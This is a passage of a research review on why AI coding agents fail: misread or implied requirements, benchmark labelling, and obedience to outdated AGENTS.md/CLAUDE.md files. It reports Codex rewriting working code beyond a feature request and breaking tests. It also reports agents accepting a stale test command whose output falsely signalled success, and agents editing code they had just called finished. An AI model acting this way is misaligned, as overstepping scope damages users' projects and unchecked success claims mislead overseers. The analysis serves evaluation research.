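4. It edits the files.
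5. It runs tests, corrects what fails and reports back.

The model can misread the task at any of the first three steps. It may misunderstand the request, miss a requirement found only in the code, or leave something it noticed out of the plan. Testing often fails to expose the mistake, because an agent that writes its own tests bases them on the same misreading.

One example is a bug in OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up messy data. OpenRefine can import tables with columns separated by tabs (TSV) or commas (CSV). According to a bug report, TSV import removed spaces from the beginning and end of values even when the setting for this was off. The developers added two lines of code that stop the TSV reader from trimming.

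An agent could instead switch off trimming for both formats. That would fix the reported bug but also change CSV import, which has to stay as it was. The existing tests would catch the error only if they covered spaces in CSV files. Keeping CSV import unchanged is an implied requirement, because the complaint is only about TSV and a careful developer would probably leave CSV alone without being told.

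### Where agents go wrong

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses the OpenRefine bug to introduce a test for finding the stage at which an agent goes wrong. The test has 113 bug fixes and 50 new features, 163 tasks in all, from 31 Python and Java projects. The projects average about 272,500 lines of code, and the requests average 301 words. Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) tried every task twice with each of six models, for a total of 5,868 runs.

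To judge more than the final code, the researchers prepared two references for each task. For the first, GPT-5.4 compared the request with the project and the developers' finished change, then wrote questions and answers about what the request had left implicit. For OpenRefine, one question is whether the fix should apply to every format, and the answer is no. Each task has an average of 4.5 implicit points, in six categories drawn from interviews with ten software engineers. GPT-5.4 also wrote the second reference, a plan, and the researchers checked each step by having an agent write code from it. Two of the researchers reviewed all the references.

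GPT-5.6 Sol then read the record of each failed run and picked the earliest stage at which it had departed from the references. These are the results for the 18 combinations of agent and model:

| Outcome | Share of all runs, lowest to highest combination |
|---|---|
| Solved | 17.8% to 49.7% |
| Failed on the requirements | 24.5% to 46.0% |
| Failed in planning | 5.5% to 17.8% |
| Failed in writing the code | 7.4% to 37.4% |

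On average, agents solved 31.5% of the tasks. OpenCode with Kimi K3 did best and Codex with MiniMax-M3 did worst. Agents failed on the requirements or the plan in 46.7% of runs, about two thirds of all failures. Failures on the requirements were the largest category for most combinations of agent and model.

As in Kariyappa and Suh's analysis, counting only the earliest failure makes the first category larger, so the figures don't show how many runs would have succeeded if the agent had known every requirement.

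### One model in two agents

Codex and Claude Code solved almost the same share of tasks when both ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but they failed in different ways:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 40.5% | 39.3% |
| Failed on the requirements | 26.4% | 40.5% |
| Failed in writing or checking the code | 23.9% | 7.4% |
| Failed in planning or for another reason | 9.2% | 12.8% |

Codex got past the requirements stage in 73.6% of its runs and solved the task in 55% of those. Claude Code got past that stage in 59.5% of its runs and solved the task in 66% of those. Codex was apparently better at working out the task and Claude Code at carrying it out, but their final scores were nearly equal. A developer who saw only those scores would have no reason to improve the two agents differently.

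Because the model was the same, the difference probably comes from the harness, meaning its instructions, its tools and the way it presents files to the model. Zhou and colleagues didn't vary these separately, so the cause is unknown. Part of the difference may come from how much each agent writes down, since the judge worked from the records and could mistake a lack of explanation for a lack of understanding. Averaged over all six models, OpenCode solved slightly more tasks than Claude Code (33.0% and 32.8%), yet its records named the place to edit only 43.8% of the time, compared with 79.7% for Claude Code.

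### Four percentages that don't measure the same thing

Three other tests also report how often agents misunderstand requirements, and their figures range from 14% to over 60%.

In *SWE-Compass*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 label 600 failed runs by each of three models. Claude put 34% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures under "requirement misinterpretation", the highest share of the three. But that category includes choosing the wrong files and missing the root cause of a bug, which an agent can do even after reading the request correctly. For example, it may correctly identify which crash to prevent but attribute it to the wrong function.

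*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) sets a much larger job. The agent gets the release notes for the next version of a Python project, along with any discussions they link to, and has to make all the changes. There are 48 tasks, and the developers edited 21 files per task on average. GPT-5 failed 38 of the tasks with the agent used in this analysis. GPT-5-mini assigned each failed run one main cause. For more than 60% of GPT-5's failures (at least 23 runs), it chose "instruction following", which means that the agent misread, ignored or departed from the notes and in effect solved the wrong task.

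Release notes can be vague as instructions because developers write them for users of the new version. One note describes a command that "no longer silently overwrites existing sections", but a reader needs the linked discussion to learn that the command should stop with an error message instead. GPT-5 solved ten tasks with the linked discussions and eight without them, so the discussions made some difference, though a gap of two tasks is too small to show how much.

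The share is also high because GPT-5 makes few errors of other kinds. If a weak model misreads 16 tasks and fails another 24 because of broken edits, misreading accounts for 40% of its failures. If a better model misreads the same 16 tasks but fails only 10 others because of broken edits, misreading accounts for 62% of its failures.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) adapted 75 tasks to test agents in conversation with a simulated user, who begins with a vague request, looks at the agent's code and adds requirements one at a time. The user imitates a terse senior developer who objects to details, a common type in real records of coding sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it got every requirement at the start and 26.7% in conversation. GPT-5.5 solved 48.0% and 24.7%, respectively.

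GPT-5.5 then labelled 287 failed runs and could give a run several labels. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs, and another third were for forgotten requirements, which the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented. About 14% were for misinterpretation or a bad assumption. In one case, the user specified that an error object stores a list of errors, and the agent treated the whole list as a single error. Another 12% were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a fault in the test.

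| Study | Reported share | What it is a share of | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 24.5% to 46.0% | All runs, including successful ones | Missed or misunderstood requirements, stated or implied |
| Xu and colleagues | 34% | 600 failed runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Misunderstandings, wrong files and missed causes |
| Le and colleagues | Over 60% | GPT-5's failed runs | Misreading, ignoring or departing from the release notes |
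| Raghavendra and colleagues | About 14% | Labels on 287 failed runs by five models | Misunderstandings, and assumptions made instead of asking |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because their definitions, tasks and models differ. They also have different bases, and converting them to the same one is only partly possible. For Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 40.5% of all runs failed on requirements, which is 67% of the failed runs. The 14% is a share of labels, so it can't be converted to a share of failed runs without knowing how many labels there were. With 300 labels, it would be 42 labels, enough to cover 15% of the failed runs. With 400, it would be 56, enough to cover 20%.

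Forgotten requirements are especially hard to classify because they can be either misreadings or execution failures. One task concerned a message queue in which several programs wait to receive messages but only one is active at a time. In separate messages, the user asked for a way to promote a waiting program manually and for a notice to any program that is demoted. The agent added manual promotion but didn't make it notify the demoted program. This may have been a coding oversight, or the agent may have read the request for a notice as not covering manual promotions.

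According to a grading model, the three strongest agents had addressed more than 90% of the stated goals by the end of the conversation, but they solved only 19% to 27% of the tasks. Knowing what the user wanted was apparently not enough for the agents to solve most tasks.

### Can the labels be trusted?

Language models assigned the labels in all four studies, and only some of the researchers checked the labels against human judgments. Zhou and colleagues compared 50 of their model judge's decisions with a human consensus, and 46 matched. Xu and colleagues relied on an earlier study in which a judge and human experts agreed 87% of the time. Le and colleagues left the check for future work. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled its own failures in SWE-Compass, and GPT-5.5 was a judge, one of the models tested and one of the two simulated users in SWE-INTERACT.

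The 46 matches suggest that the judge is reliable, but they don't show that the references were fair. If a reference contains a requirement nobody could have inferred, a human and a model will both mark the agent down for missing it.

This is the more serious problem for SWE-RPG, because GPT-5.4 could see the finished change when it wrote down what the request had "implied". The later checks made sure that the project, the change and the plan supported each point, and that no point revealed the implementation. They didn't establish that a developer could have worked out each point beforehand. A developer could easily have worked out the limit to TSV import. But suppose a request for a search function doesn't say what should happen when nothing matches, and the developers chose to return an empty list. In hindsight, that choice looks like a requirement, although an error message might have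 been just as reasonable.

Agents did worst on requirements about code structure and naming and about the details of data. Codex's records covered only 42% of the points in each category. A project's conventions sometimes settle such questions, but these are also the requirements most likely to reflect an arbitrary choice by the developers, which an agent can't infer. Hidden tests that require more than the prompt also penalize agents for missing requirements they weren't given.

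A fairer reference would come from developers who saw only the request and the original project. Researchers could keep the points that most of these developers inferred, much as Li and colleagues kept only the pairs of prompts on which their human raters agreed. Until someone does this, the 24.5% to 46.0% is best read as the share of runs that missed something the final change got right, even though a careful developer would have missed some of the same things.

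The lower figure from SWE-INTERACT fits this interpretation. In that benchmark, the user eventually states most of the requirements, so the agent has less to infer, and outright misunderstandings are much rarer than bugs or forgotten requirements.

### Rules that apply to every request

Projects usually keep their standing rules for agents in a text file called AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. The file may include the test command, the layout of the code and the required style. The agent reads it at the start of every session.

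When an agent obeys a rule, it might have done the same thing without it. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart from those where the rule changed what the agent did. They gave 12 models 60 coding jobs, three times each, and checked 256 rules one by one. The rules were in project files, system prompts, users' messages and the descriptions of tools and skills. They also ran jobs on nine models with the rule removed, to learn which rules go against a model's habits. Where that evidence was missing, they relied mostly on their own earlier labels.

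The models obeyed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against their habits. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points. This understates the effect of habit, because the overall rate includes the rules that go against it. If those rules make up a share w of the verdicts, then

gap between the two kinds of rule = (overall rate − rate against habit) / (1 − w).

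Here w is 52%, so models obeyed the remaining rules about 12 points more often (5.8 / 0.48).

Models were only slightly more likely to leave out a required action than to take a forbidden one. They broke 23.8% of the rules that demand an action or set a minimum, such as running a check after every edit, and 20.8% of those that forbid something or set a maximum. Rules of the first kind accounted for 77.1% of the 8,440 failures largely because most of the rules were of that kind. An omission alone also doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the rule, decided that it didn't apply, or meant to follow it but stopped too soon.

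The exact rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.2 helped decide 87% of the verdicts, and when the researchers tried another judge on 116 of them, the two agreed only 62% of the time, not much better than chance. But the effect of habit doesn't depend on the judge. In about 5,000 verdicts made by programs alone, the gap between the overall rate and the rate against habit was even larger, at 13 points.

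In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues put contradictory rules in different places to see which ones nine older models would follow. The models gave about equal priority to project files, system prompts and users' messages, and less to tool and skill descriptions. The experiment used only four pairs of rules, so this order may not hold generally. If it does, a year-old line in a project file has about as much influence as the user's latest message.

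### Following outdated rules

That becomes a problem when the project changes and nobody updates the file. For example, a team may switch from printing messages on the screen to recording them in a log, but leave the line "Use print() for progress messages" in the file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 356 public projects, in which an automatic checker flagged references to missing code in the instruction files of 23% of the projects.

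To see what agents do in this situation, they built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file requires one convention and all the existing code uses another. The conventions covered 16 matters, such as how to report errors or store amounts of money. For each matter, the two conventions swapped places in some projects, so that a model's own preference couldn't decide the result. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol had to add a feature to each project, which involved four or five choices between the two conventions. The request didn't mention conventions.

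In half of the 320 runs, the user's personal instruction file had one extra sentence instructing the agent to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation, and to report each conflict.

Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code. The two agents differed in other ways:

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex, without | Codex, with |
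|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed every test | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Codex did the most damage when it rewrote working code to match the file. It did this in 20 runs, removing a median of 198 lines per run, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. In one, Codex replaced a set of named values that the tests needed to import. The user had asked only for a new feature, so this also went well beyond the task.

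The 90.1% isn't an error rate for real projects, because nothing in the prompt showed which source was out of date. A team that has just decided to switch to logging might write the new rule into the file before changing the old code, in which case an agent should follow the file. Xu and Wu tested only projects with an outdated file. In a project with a new rule and old code, their sentence would probably lead the agent to wrongly follow the code, though the agent would at least report the disagreement.

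### Outdated commands and paths

A wrong command should do less harm than a wrong style rule, because the command fails as soon as the agent tries it, while the style rule can stay wrong for years without causing an error. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real outdated lines in active projects: a test command, the location of some code and a procedure for adding a component. They gave two models 22 bugs to fix, with the outdated line left in place, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs.

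Agents used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and the outdated procedure in about two thirds. They never used the outdated location, because none of the tasks required it. They fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had, so measuring only success would have revealed no problem.

The test command pointed to a folder that had since moved, so it ran no tests. Agents often passed its output through a second program to shorten it, and that program reported success. In 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the repair tested nothing. The model usually found the right folder, but these runs took about two more tool calls than runs with the corrected command, an increase of a third. No agent corrected the file, so the next session would have the same problem.

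These agents read the line correctly and followed it. The error was in the specification, so an agent that understood instructions better would have tried the same command first. Deleting the line didn't help Sonnet much, because it then had to work out how to run the tests and needed as many calls as with the outdated command.

### Noticing a conflict and following the file anyway

In 79 of 80 runs of the experiment with outdated conventions, Claude Code pointed out in its final reply that CLAUDE.md and the code disagreed, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. One reply listed four modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md". The agent had read both sources correctly and concluded that the code was wrong, so its behaviour can't be misreading in the ordinary sense.

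Claude Code completed the first and last of the three steps that Kariyappa and Suh distinguish, identifying the conflict and carrying out its decision consistently. If the file really was out of date, the error was in the second step, deciding which source should take priority. Explaining the old rule more clearly would have made no difference. The extra sentence worked because it established that priority.

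Xu and Wu attribute the choice to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the file as instructions, and Claude Code adds that these override default behaviour. The code arrives later, as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, because otherwise commands in a web page or document could take control of an agent. As a result, an outdated description in the file takes priority over the code itself.

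The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because an agent that simply obeys explicit instructions would also follow the file, and then the extra sentence. A stronger test would present the same outdated rule once as an instruction and once as ordinary documentation that the agent opens with a tool. Claude Code also followed the file less than half the time on conventions for money and on those for configuration, so rank can't be the only influence.

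It is harder to tell what Codex detected. It reported a conflict in only two runs without the sentence, but it must have detected a difference in at least the 20 runs where it changed old code to match the file. In the other 60 runs, it followed the file without comment, and its final replies can't show whether it had considered the code.

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a similar gap between an agent's stated judgement and its actions. A simulated user asked Codex and Claude Code to refactor 60 fairly clean Java programs (improve the code's structure without changing what it does), then repeated the request for ten rounds in all, without ever naming a problem. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first round, but across five models the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. On ten larger student programs,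 Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the rounds in which it seemed to say that no change was needed.

This only partly supports the point about priority. The user kept asking for changes, so an agent that edited code it thought was finished was putting an explicit request above its own opinion, as many users would want. The case of the outdated file is different, because there the user had asked only for a feature.

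The rate of contradictions is also doubtful. Jiang and colleagues used a keyword program to find replies that declined to make changes, and they tuned it to recognise rounds without edits. Of the roughly 597 rounds it flagged, 430 had no edits and about 167 did. They count those 167 as mistakes when reporting the program's accuracy, but as contradictions when reporting the agents' behaviour. Some may not be contradictions, since an agent might write that one method is already well structured while it improves another. Someone would have to read the 167 replies to find out how many contradict the edits.
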